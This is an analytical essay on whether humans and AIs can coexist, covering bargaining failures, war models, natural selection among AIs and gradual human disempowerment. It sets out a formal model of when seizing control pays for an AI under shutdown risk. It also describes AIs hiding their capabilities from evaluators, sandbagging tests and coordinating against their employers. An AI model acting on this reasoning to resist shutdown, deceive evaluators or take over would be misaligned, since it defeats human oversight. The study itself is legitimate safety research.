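# Peace and Conflict Among Different Kinds of Minds, and the Institutions That Could Keep Them Plural

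## What peace among different kinds of minds means

The question of peace among different kinds of minds is whether humans, artificial intelligence (AI) systems and perhaps altered descendants of humans can share a world without destroying or subjugating each other. A kind of mind is a group of agents that differ from others in how they think, what they want or how they reproduce. Humans are one kind, and the copies of a single AI model are another. Most of the tools for studying this question come from research on war between states, and some come from law, ecology and political philosophy. Much of the writing is recent because companies only recently began releasing AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions to pursue a goal.

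### The minds in question

Every war and every treaty so far has had humans on both sides. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes biological minds as a small corner of the space of minds that AI technology could produce. Some of the new minds are AI systems from different companies, with different training and instructions. Others may be human in origin. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) considers people whose motives biotechnology has altered, and emulations, which are computer models of a person's brain accurate enough to continue that person's thinking.

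Copying is probably the deepest difference. A human population needs decades to double, while anyone with enough hardware can duplicate a digital mind almost at once. Bostrom and Shulman point out that one person, one vote would have to change once somebody can mass-produce voters who reliably back a cause. Lifespan also becomes less meaningful, because one copy may run for a few minutes and vanish, while a stored copy could start up again years later.

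Digital minds may also run much faster than brains. If a society that has one war or revolution a century sped up a hundredfold, it would have one a year, and a human would live through dozens of them. This is why Bostrom and Shulman think human security would require a peace far more durable than any in history.

What harms one kind of mind may not harm another. Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to software. Hacking can destroy or rewrite a digital population and leave its computers working for the attacker, whereas massacring a human population destroys the economy the attacker hoped to seize. A group of digital minds may also not care about losing members as long as the group's aim survives, in which case threats to punish individuals would not influence it.

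According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an AI agent's goals come from a mixture of its training data, the rewards it received, its maker's instructions and its user's request, which no human fully controls or observes. The paper uses "goal" in a thin sense, meaning that treating these systems as goal-seeking is the best way to predict and influence what they do, which can be true whether or not they are conscious.

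Their main subject is how to tell where one agent stops and the next begins, a puzzle that human politics never had to face. They imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and enlists several other companies' models. When the job ends in a crime, it is unclear whether eighteen agents took part, or one, or some other number. Their answer depends on the agents' goals, and they explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Nobody can tell the twins apart, so Anna takes the blame for everything. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets her way, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on. Only a penalty on both will then work, so for legal purposes they are a single agent.

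A kind of mind is different from a party to a conflict. Two copies of one model with opposed tasks are the same kind of mind but opposing parties. Goldstein thinks this distinction matters less than it seems, since the same analysis of war covers one superintelligent system, a swarm of identical copies and a union of unlike AIs. That is reasonable for bargaining calculations, but less convincing once somebody has to keep a promise, because the other side needs to know which agents the promise binds.

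### Kinds of intelligence, or more and less of one thing

The phrase "different kinds of minds" assumes that minds differ in more than degree, which some researchers doubt, at least for intelligence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides intelligence realists and intelligence pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that scientists can discover and use to rank animals, people and machines. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a body and an environment, with no common scale for comparing them.

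Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in what direction it has walked. The same method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Pluralists conclude that how good a navigator is depends on the place, so none is best overall. Realists reply that ants and humans use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the mind of the person analysing it. A researcher may also take a position in between, believing in a universal capacity but testing one skill at a time because no universal test is practical yet.

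The dispute became public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but claimed that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that humans, with their finite time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and cannot see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen looks brilliant at chess only beside other humans, since an ordinary computer can run a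 program that beats him easily.

Some data bears on the narrower question of whether AI systems differ from each other in kind. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model predicts scores on thirty-nine tests very well. In a separate analysis of seventeen tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. Pairs from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). These results give the realists some support, but all the systems compared are AI models, many with similar designs and training data, so the results are weak evidence about whether humans belong on the same scale. The "Claudiness" in the title, named after Anthropic's Claude models, is a pattern that remains after accounting for general capability, which suggests that a model's maker has some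 influence on its pattern of scores.

The dispute matters for peace because it changes what the weaker party has to offer. If realists are right, the leading kind of mind will tend to lead at everything, including war, but if pluralists are right, each kind may keep some strengths that the others lack, which is a reason to trade. Pluralism also carries a danger, because minds with no common measure will struggle to understand each other or to judge who would win a fight. Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists worry about one superintelligence, while pluralists worry about many separate harms in different fields.

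Humans could lose their niche even if there is no such thing as general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it exists, yet the goal they set for the field is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. LeCun's remark that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things" is correct whether or not general intelligence exists. Two systems of equal ability can want different things and multiply at different rates, and that is enough to make them different kinds.

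### Four outcomes

Plurality is a state in which several kinds of mind continue to exist and none controls all the others. The best case is a stable plurality, which lasts even when the strong become weak and the weak become strong. A mere modus vivendi is not stable, because each side keeps the truce only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile.

War is the most familiar alternative to peace. Goldstein uses the word broadly to mean any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal. In this sense, AIs could fight a war without a government or territory, for example by waging a guerrilla campaign inside an existing country.

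In displacement, one kind of mind loses resources, numbers or influence through competition, without a war. Nobody has to intend it, and every transaction involved may be legal and voluntary.

Finally, a singleton may rule. A singleton is a single decision-maker with no rival in the world, such as an AI system, a human dictator or a world government.

Two of these four outcomes, a singleton and displacement, can be perfectly peaceful, but neither is plural. Under a singleton there may be no violence because nobody is left who could fight. It might even treat every kind of mind under it well, but they would live by its permission. Bostrom and Shulman's discussion of AI systems built to enforce permanent treaties and constitutions shows how little peace alone guarantees. Exact copies of a committed enforcer could uphold tyranny as reliably as minority rights or the renunciation of war.

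A peaceful race for growth may also end in conquest or in rule by one. Bostrom and Shulman think that rivals with access to the resources of outer space may prefer to race to outgrow each other, since an immediate attack would bring heavy losses. Once one of them has grown far larger than the rest, it can easily coerce them.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

Whether different kinds of mind can live together depends partly on how far their interests conflict. Game theorists call a situation a game when each party's result depends on what the others choose. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how the parties' interests line up. They range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the other, to pure conflict, where one party's gain is always the other's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which interests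 partly agree and partly clash.

Few types of games are pure conflict, in which the players have no interest in common. There are 144 games with two players and two choices each, if we distinguish them only by how each player ranks the four possible results, and in the overwhelming majority the players share some interest. This count doesn't measure how often each type occurs in life, but Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is rare there too. They add that a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. This is not wholly reassuring for humans, who could be the player the other two cooperate against.

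A shared interest does not guarantee a good result, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose two kinds of mind must each decide, without a binding agreement, whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets a payoff of 3. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Arming gives the higher payoff whatever the other side does, 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't arm and 1 instead of 0 if it does. So both arm and get 1 each, though both would have preferred 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

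In some mixed-motive games, neither side gains by abandoning mutual restraint. Goldstein describes two sides already at war who choose between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, while a side that escalates alone gets only 0.3, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual total war, which gives each side 0.1, is also a Nash equilibrium. Which of the two they reach depends on what each side expects the other to do.

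The prisoner's dilemma leaves out negotiation, which is a large part of most disputes that could lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states that can negotiate ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. Both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have given them and avoid the destruction, so the fact that each expects to gain from war isn't enough to explain why they fight. The lack of a world government to stop them explains only why they are able to.

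For example, suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a pot worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10.

- Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A.
- Fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B.

A will accept any share above 50, and B will accept any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, if the pot is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which here is 20 out of 100.

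Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side can prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value. Third, the sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over. He defends the third by pointing out that money or concessions elsewhere can make up the difference, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He defends the second by arguing that leaders normally want to hold on to territory and power, so they avoid bets that could lose them everything. This describes human leaders, and whether it would hold for an AI system depends on how the system was made.

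The model also shows why differences between minds matter. Fearon measures the costs of war against the value of winning, so a mind that cares intensely about the prize, or very little about casualties, has low costs. So does an attacker who can capture computers intact. If the costs in the example fell from 10 to 2 on each side, the range of peaceful deals would shrink to between 58 and 62, leaving much less room for error.

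When a contest is very lopsided, the model still predicts peace, but the weaker side may be left with nothing. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.95 and the costs are again 10. Fighting is then worth 85 to A and −5 to B, so B would rather hand over the entire pot than fight. When the gap is greater still, Goldstein thinks the model no longer applies, just as it doesn't apply to a person stepping on an anthill. He confines his analysis to AIs whose power is broadly comparable to humanity's.

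Wars still happen, and writers disagree about what to expect when the parties are different kinds of mind. One view is that bargaining between them will break down because they will misjudge each other's strength and be unable to trust each other's promises. Another is that war will hardly matter, because the kind that multiplies and earns fastest will displace the others without it. Some conclude that kinds that keep diverging can stay at peace only under a common ruler. Others think trade and private-law rights (to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm) would give each kind more to gain from peace than from conquest. Still others think shared rules can hold very different minds together even if those minds never come to share values.

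## The view that bargaining between unlike minds breaks down

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, accepts the bargaining model's case for peace but still sees a significant chance of war between humans and AIs. His paper, published in *AI and Society* in 2025, starts from two obstacles to a deal that Fearon identified thirty years earlier. The sides may disagree about who would win, since each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to war.

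Goldstein thinks both obstacles are greater between AIs and humans than between states. He assumes each side acts rationally, so his argument does not depend on a hateful AI or a panicking general. Peace among humans, he says, depends on things people rarely notice, such as long experience of each other, slow changes in power and shared conventions about where to stop. Engineers who build AI agents from scratch may not reproduce any of these.

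### Disagreement about who would win

In this version of the example, the pot is still worth 100 and war still costs each side 10, but A and B disagree about the odds. A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so it expects fighting to yield 80 − 10 = 70 and demands at least 70. B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, so B expects fighting to yield 50 − 10 = 40 and will concede at most 60. No split satisfies both, so they fight, even though at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

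This is mutual optimism, the simplest kind of information failure. The bargaining range disappears when the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the value of the pot, exceeds the combined costs of war. Here that product is 30 and the combined costs are 20. If war cost each side 20 instead of 10, the same disagreement would leave room for a deal.

Goldstein argues that AI power is unusually hard to estimate, for several reasons. AIs and humans have never fought each other, as hostile states often have. They might fight over networks and information instead of land, using weapons never tested on the other side. A score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely an AI is to win. Training also produces strategies that no designer wrote, and a system may behave in surprising ways outside its training conditions. Finally, AIs would make decisions far faster than human commanders.

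Two sides that both find the odds hard to estimate might still agree, for instance by both calling them even. Goldstein recognises this and argues that the estimates of AIs and humans would also diverge. They may draw different conclusions from the same data. Both have reasons to bluff, and bluffing works better when the other side knows little. Humans may also be overconfident, because many of them doubt that AIs could ever be more than obedient tools. In the example, human leaders who were certain of victory would value fighting at 90 and offer the AIs at most 10. The AIs would accept that only if they put their own chance of winning at 0.2 or less.

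Some of this applies to states too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so the United States and China could each go to war expecting to win. One side might not know that a secret cyberattack had already crippled it. As armies come to depend on AI, wars between states will also become harder to predict, and the contrast Goldstein draws will probably shrink.

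Mutual optimism also tends to fade once fighting starts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) notes that after a few years of civil war the fighters usually know each other's strength and tactics well, so ignorance is a poor explanation of why long wars continue. If that holds for unlike minds, misjudgment could start a war between them but would not keep it going for long.

### Promises that the rising side would break

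A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a fight. Goldstein worries that humans can expect AIs to become much stronger, and so cannot rely on them to keep a bargain made today.

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide in each of the next ten periods. If they go to war, each side loses 10 once, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win with probability 0.6 in the first period, but only 0.2 in any later period.

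- If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590.
- If A waits, it can get at most the full 100 in the first period. The other nine periods are worth 900, and B can expect 0.8 × 900 − 10 = 710 by fighting for them. B will therefore leave A no more than 190, which makes waiting worth at most 290.

So A attacks, even though neither side has misjudged anything and a better deal exists. If B gave A 600 of the 1,000, A would have 600 instead of the 590 it expects from a war now, and B would have 400 instead of 390. But B would have to keep to this deal after becoming the stronger side, when it could do better by fighting. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe B's promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

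Under Powell's general test, bargaining fails if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, this amount rises from 390 to 710, an increase of 320, while the surplus is only 20.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in nine equal steps, B could keep A from attacking by giving it everything in the first period, 91 in the second, 82 in the third, and so on down to 10 in the last. These shares add up to 590, which is what A expects from attacking at once. B's promise is credible because at each point B gives only what A could still win by force.

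Goldstein expects the rise of AI to be fast. AI performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, a pattern called scaling laws, so humans can see the shift coming. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems may also speed up the development of better ones, and Rendall and colleagues think the work coding agents now do at AI companies is arguably an early stage of this. States have gone to war over much slower changes. Some historians think Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia's rise, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

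Some bargains would themselves shift power between the parties. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs in every later dispute, while being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them. Limiting the right to self-improvement would reduce that shift but not eliminate it. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, where Israel and its neighbours fought in 1967 over high ground that would give whoever held it an advantage in the next war.

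A promise can also fail because the side that made it has changed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States might reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They note that a government's aims can change when its staff changes or when overwhelming power tempts it, so its good intentions today are weak evidence of its intentions later. The problem may be worse with AIs, since a company can retrain a model or replace it within months.

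### Limits that both sides would recognise

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war escalates. Even two sides that both want a limited war have to settle on the same limit, perhaps without being able to talk. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, which are solutions that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to choose them. For example, people who win a prize only if they all name the same positive number tend to say 1. Coastlines, rivers and the line between nuclear and other weapons have served as focal points in war.

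Schelling thought a limit works best when it applies to both sides, so that each spares the other's cities to protect its own. Goldstein doubts that AIs would have anything equivalent to protect. If every AI system can fight, there are no AI civilians. Data centres may be in human cities, so attacking them would kill people. Distance helps keep the peace between continents because an army weakens as it moves away from home, but distance doesn't weaken software in the same way. Even tit for tat, which means answering each act in kind, requires some agreement on which acts are equivalent.

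This is probably the weakest of the three causes. It explains why a war might get worse, but in the bargaining model the prospect of a worse war makes a deal easier to reach. If each side expects to lose 30 from unlimited fighting, the range of peaceful splits grows from 20 to 60. The missing conventions may also be less foreign to AIs than Goldstein supposes. Today's language models are trained on human writing, which is full of borders, truces and rules about prisoners, so they may be able to predict which limits humans expect. Goldstein himself revives a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists" in advance, which might match each human city with a cluster of computers.

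### Remedies that can work against each other

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each cause. To reduce information failures, he recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence similarly to humans. To limit power shifts, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. To address missing focal points, he would make AIs and humans more alike, for instance by giving AIs a territory of their own.

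The cap has the best theoretical support. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength to reassure a declining one. He proved that in a model with complete information, power shifts never lead to war if the sides can bargain over the sources of power as well as the prize. In the ten-period example, B could accept limits that keep A's later chance of winning at 0.54 instead of 0.2. Waiting would then be worth up to 596 to A, compared with 590 for attacking, and B would still do better than in a war.

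States have made such deals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, and the United States, whose navy was growing fast, scrapped battleships it was still building.

Chadefaux also shows when this solution fails, and AI looks like a hard case. Bargaining over power can break down when capabilities come in large lumps, when the rising side cares less about the future than the declining one, or when the same thing provides both power and wealth. A country can scrap battleships without becoming much poorer, but China might refuse to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. General AI ability resembles economic growth more than battleships, because a cap on what AIs can do in war would probably also restrict what they can do in medicine or business.

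Measuring AI capability and capping it may also interfere with each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A highly capable AI then gains by appearing weaker, whether or not its goals match human goals. If highly capable AIs are not too common, and each loses less by hiding than it can expect to gain by continuing to run, they all hide and the tests give no information about capability. Researchers can already get language models to deliberately underperform on such tests. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone.

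Even accurate measurement can make war more likely. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain went to war after it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it then knew it could not accept his terms. Similarly, a precise forecast of AI progress might settle the argument about today's odds but convince humans that their own odds are about to get much worse. Without a cap, better measurement could therefore make a preventive attack more tempting. Patell and Guest make the converse point that a rival state needs less reassurance if it doubts that AI will ever give the United States a decisive advantage.

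### When takeover pays for an AI

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, January 2026) models the choice facing a single AI, without bargaining. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period it runs, and in each period humans may shut it down for good, with probability *p*. It can instead seize control at a one-off cost *C*. Doing so also forfeits that period's reward but permanently ends the risk of shutdown. The AI's patience, *γ*, is the present value of a reward of 1 in the next period and is less than 1.

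Staying cooperative is worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)), and takeover is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. Takeover therefore pays whenever *C* is below this threshold:

*C*\* = *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

With a patience of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, the threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods of reward to escape that risk. With a patience of 0.9 and a 10% risk, the threshold is only about 3.7. Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by taking over, either because takeover conflicts with its values or because human controls make its losses from takeover exceed its gains. If the AI would gain or break even, humans who foresee this will try to shut it down first.

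Goldstein and Saklakov agree that each side's fear of the other's next move can start a conflict. But Saklakov's result relies on strong assumptions, including that takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown instead, the patient AI facing a 1% risk would need a better than 51% chance of success before it tried, even if the attempt had no other downside. An AI much weaker than humanity would not have that chance.

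The formula also shows that the two sides could bargain over the risk of shutdown. If that risk is zero, the threshold falls to −1, so the AI would lose by taking over even at a takeover cost of zero. The AI in this model wants only to keep running, and control over humans adds nothing to its reward. At a takeover cost of 10, the patient AI would stay peaceful if the risk of shutdown were below about one in 800 per period. Humans would have to promise not to use the off-switch, and the AI would have to believe them, so humans have a commitment problem too. An AI that also wanted human land or energy would have a reason to fight even if it were safe from shutdown.

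### Testing the prediction of war

One reader of Goldstein's online summary objected that an AI may be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane. But bargaining doesn't require conversation or mutual understanding. Mohseni notes that in his bargaining model, it is enough for each side's actions to affect the other. Unlike a hurricane, a system that pursues goals will usually respond to incentives.

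A better objection is that AIs may be easier to inspect than states. A company can run copies of its own model through a thousand simulated crises, but no government lets a rival test its general staff this way. States have good reasons to resist inspection, because an inspector who learns where the weapons are can use that knowledge to attack. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a hypothetical arrangement in which each side's general tours the other's bases and negotiates using what they saw, but keeps no memory that could help in an attack. Human generals cannot forget on demand, but a digital inspector could perhaps meet this condition if both sides agreed to delete it after it had reported a single estimate of the odds.

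This weakens Goldstein's claim about information, but only for AIs that humans can still inspect. A system that has escaped or belongs to a hostile government would be as hard to inspect as any foreign army. And an AI that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Inspection also does little to solve the problem of power shifts, because knowing exactly how strong an AI is today does not make its promises about next year more credible.

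The model treats AIs and humans as two sides, but neither group need act as one. Goldstein accepts that AIs would need a way to act together. He suggests that they could begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money for shared projects, and eventually fund their own police. These steps would take time and leave traces, and copies working for rival companies may have little reason to join. Goldstein recommends building AIs with varied designs to make coordination harder. He illustrates the difficulty with Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that fails to overpower a man with six bullets because nobody can organise the rush.

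Humans are also divided, which matters for the power-shift argument because a preventive war requires a declining side that sees its decline and can act on it. Some humans own the AI companies, some governments expect AI to strengthen them against other governments, and many people simply find the systems useful. These groups are not obviously losing power as AI improves, so they have little reason to attack. If a conflict came, it might well have humans and AIs on both sides. Such divisions would not necessarily prevent conflict. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from takeover could draw all the others into conflict, and Chadefaux finds that third parties can make it harder to negotiate over power.

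While humans remain in control, a preventive attack may also be nonviolent. Mohseni describes the same commitment problem as Goldstein, but in his version the declining side halts the development of more capable AI. This can waste large benefits that both sides would have preferred to share. Goldstein's argument predicts war only once AIs are strong enough to resist being switched off.

Companies, religions and neighbouring states pursue conflicting goals for generations, mostly without war, and Goldstein agrees that most conflicts do not end in war. Yet nearly all of these rivalries involve uncertainty and doubtful promises. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. So even if Goldstein is right that the conditions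 are worse between AIs and humans, this raises the risk by an unknown amount from a low starting point. Experts disagree about the risk even between countries, where Patell and Guest note that estimates of how likely AI is to provoke preventive conflict vary dramatically.

But all of those rivals were human, and few could double their strength in a year. The peaceful record is good evidence about slow shifts in power between similar parties, where the model also predicts peace, but much weaker evidence about the fast shifts that worry Goldstein most.

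Fast shifts also make his model harder to apply, because it covers only roughly equal powers. An AI population that grew explosively might be roughly as powerful as humans for only months. The danger of war he describes would then be concentrated in that period, when AIs were strong enough to resist humans but not yet strong enough to ignore them.

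## The view that the fitter kind displaces the others without war

On this view, displacement could leave humans with little income, land or influence even if they never fight AIs. A data centre that outbids a farmer for land breaks no treaty, but humans' losses from many such sales could accumulate.

### Selection among AIs

The current version of the argument comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members vary, whose later members resemble earlier ones, and whose variants spread at different rates. These conditions don't require genes, and AIs meet all three. AIs vary because companies train and instruct them differently. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse data, designs and code.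 Some models spread faster because more customers choose them.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at the expense of others, whatever their intentions. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has all the law-abiding one's options and more, so it will tend to earn more. An AI that a business can't easily switch off is also more likely to still be running next year than one it can switch off easily. A generation of AIs could last only minutes, so such advantages would add up quickly. If this is right, it won't be enough for some developers to build considerate AIs, because the selfish ones will outcompete them.

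Lewontin's conditions show that selection will occur, but not what it will favour. Hendrycks illustrates evolution outside biology with web browsers. Internet Explorer had an advantage for years because Microsoft stopped users from removing it, which fits his point about products that are hard to get rid of. But people eventually left it for Chrome because Chrome worked better, so selection rewarded usefulness to humans. Hendrycks accepts that usefulness helps an AI spread, but he worries that appearing useful helps too, since people reward what they believe to be good work. His argument is therefore stronger for work that people struggle to check, such as long-term strategy, than for a program that either runs or crashes.

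We also can't infer what happens to humans from selection among AIs. AIs could compete ruthlessly with each other and leave humans alone, as long as they didn't use much of what humans need.

### When competitors can both survive

In ecology, the competitive exclusion principle holds that two species living off a single resource cannot both persist at steady numbers. Wang and Liu (2019) review the classical proof in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*. Each species has a break-even level of the resource, at which its births match its deaths. Suppose the first species breaks even at 6 units of the resource and the second at 5. The second keeps growing until it has reduced the resource to 5 units, which is too little to sustain the first, so the first dies out. The same happens with any difference in break-even levels, however small.

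Most competitors share some resources but not all of them. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe that case. If *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of humans and *N*<sub>2</sub> the number of AIs, their rates of growth are:

- humans: *r*<sub>1</sub>*N*<sub>1</sub>(1 − (*N*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*N*<sub>2</sub>)/*K*<sub>1</sub>)
- AIs: *r*<sub>2</sub>*N*<sub>2</sub>(1 − (*N*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>21</sub>*N*<sub>1</sub>)/*K*<sub>2</sub>)

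*K*<sub>1</sub> is the largest number of humans that the world could support without AIs, given its farmland, water, energy and technology. *K*<sub>2</sub> is the equivalent limit for AIs, which depends on chips, electricity and sites for data centres. *a*<sub>12</sub> measures how much an extra AI reduces the room for humans, compared with an extra human. An AI could do this by using land and power directly or by driving up their price. *a*<sub>21</sub> measures how much an extra human reduces the room for AIs, compared with an extra AI, for example by heating a home with electricity that a data centre could have used. *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which humans and AIs multiply when they have plenty of room.

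Both kinds survive in a stable balance if *K*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *a*<sub>12</sub>*K*<sub>2</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> is greater than *a*<sub>21</sub>*K*<sub>1</sub>. These conditions mean that a small population of either kind, human or AI, could still grow in a world full of the other.

Suppose *K*<sub>1</sub> is 100, *K*<sub>2</sub> is 1,000 and *a*<sub>21</sub> is 0.5. If *a*<sub>12</sub> is 0.05, a full population of AIs would take up 50 of the 100 places for humans, and both kinds survive, at about 51 humans and 974 AIs. Humans die out if *a*<sub>12</sub> is above the tipping point of 0.1. At 0.2, for example, the AIs would take up 200 places, which is more than humans have.

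A large enough AI population could also displace humans even if their needs overlapped only slightly. With *a*<sub>12</sub> still at 0.05, raising the AI limit to 1,500 would reduce humans to about 26, and raising it to 2,000 would eliminate them.

The decline could be gradual. If the human population would grow by 1% a year with plenty of room, and AIs were already near their limit with *a*<sub>12</sub> at 0.2, the human population would take about forty years to halve. Many countries could mistake that decline for an effect of their already falling birth rates.

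The growth rates *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> do not appear in the conditions for coexistence. Fast copying lets AIs reach their limit sooner, but in this model it doesn't let them displace anyone they wouldn't otherwise displace.

Ecologists rarely observe competitive exclusion in nature, which gives some reason for optimism. A gram of rainforest soil contains between 2,000 and 18,000 distinct microbial genomes, and the sea has far more species of plankton than one would expect from the number of resources there. Ecologists have proposed many explanations, including changing conditions, species that feed on each other's waste, and rock-paper-scissors relations in which no species beats all the others. Wang and Liu propose another, based on hunting in packs. When two members of a species chase the same prey, they have to share it, so the members of a species hinder one another more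 as it becomes common. In their simulations, this let two species live off one resource even though one died 8% faster.

Humans and AIs have fairly different needs. AIs don't eat, and humans have no direct use for most data-centre chips, although both need electricity, land and water. This makes total exclusion less likely, but an ecosystem can stay diverse while particular species die out. The coefficients are also fixed in the equations, while in an economy they depend on technology, prices and law.

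### How humans could lose ground in a peaceful economy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to expect AIs to increasingly displace humans. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today largely because they cannot run without humans. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has historically given them a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers. If AIs took over all these roles, institutions would lose much of their reason to look after people, even if no AI had turned against anybody.

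The losses would also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profit to lobby against laws that protect workers, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. The Lotka–Volterra equations can produce a similar result if AIs help humans, which makes *a*<sub>12</sub> negative. When *a*<sub>12</sub> is −0.05, humans settle at about 146, more than the 100 they could reach alone, but AIs still outnumber them more than six to one. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Comparative advantage suggests that people would still find something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee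 them a living wage.

The history of automation counts against this prediction. Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through the arrival of tractors, telephones and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones, whereas AI may learn those too. That seems right if AI eventually does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, but we can't tell from the past record how soon that will happen.

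Ownership is a more serious problem for the argument. The law does not currently let AI agents own property, so whatever they earn belongs to a person or company. People who own shares or land could live well without working, and governments could tax AI profits to support everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this could keep humans comfortable for a time, but they doubt that people would keep enough political power to protect these arrangements once nobody needed their labour. The dispute is then more about politics than competition for resources.

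*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while humans gradually lose power. The two may not go together, because chip factories and power grids depend on courts, schools and stable government. If those institutions decayed far enough, the growth of AI might stall.

### Two models of coexistence

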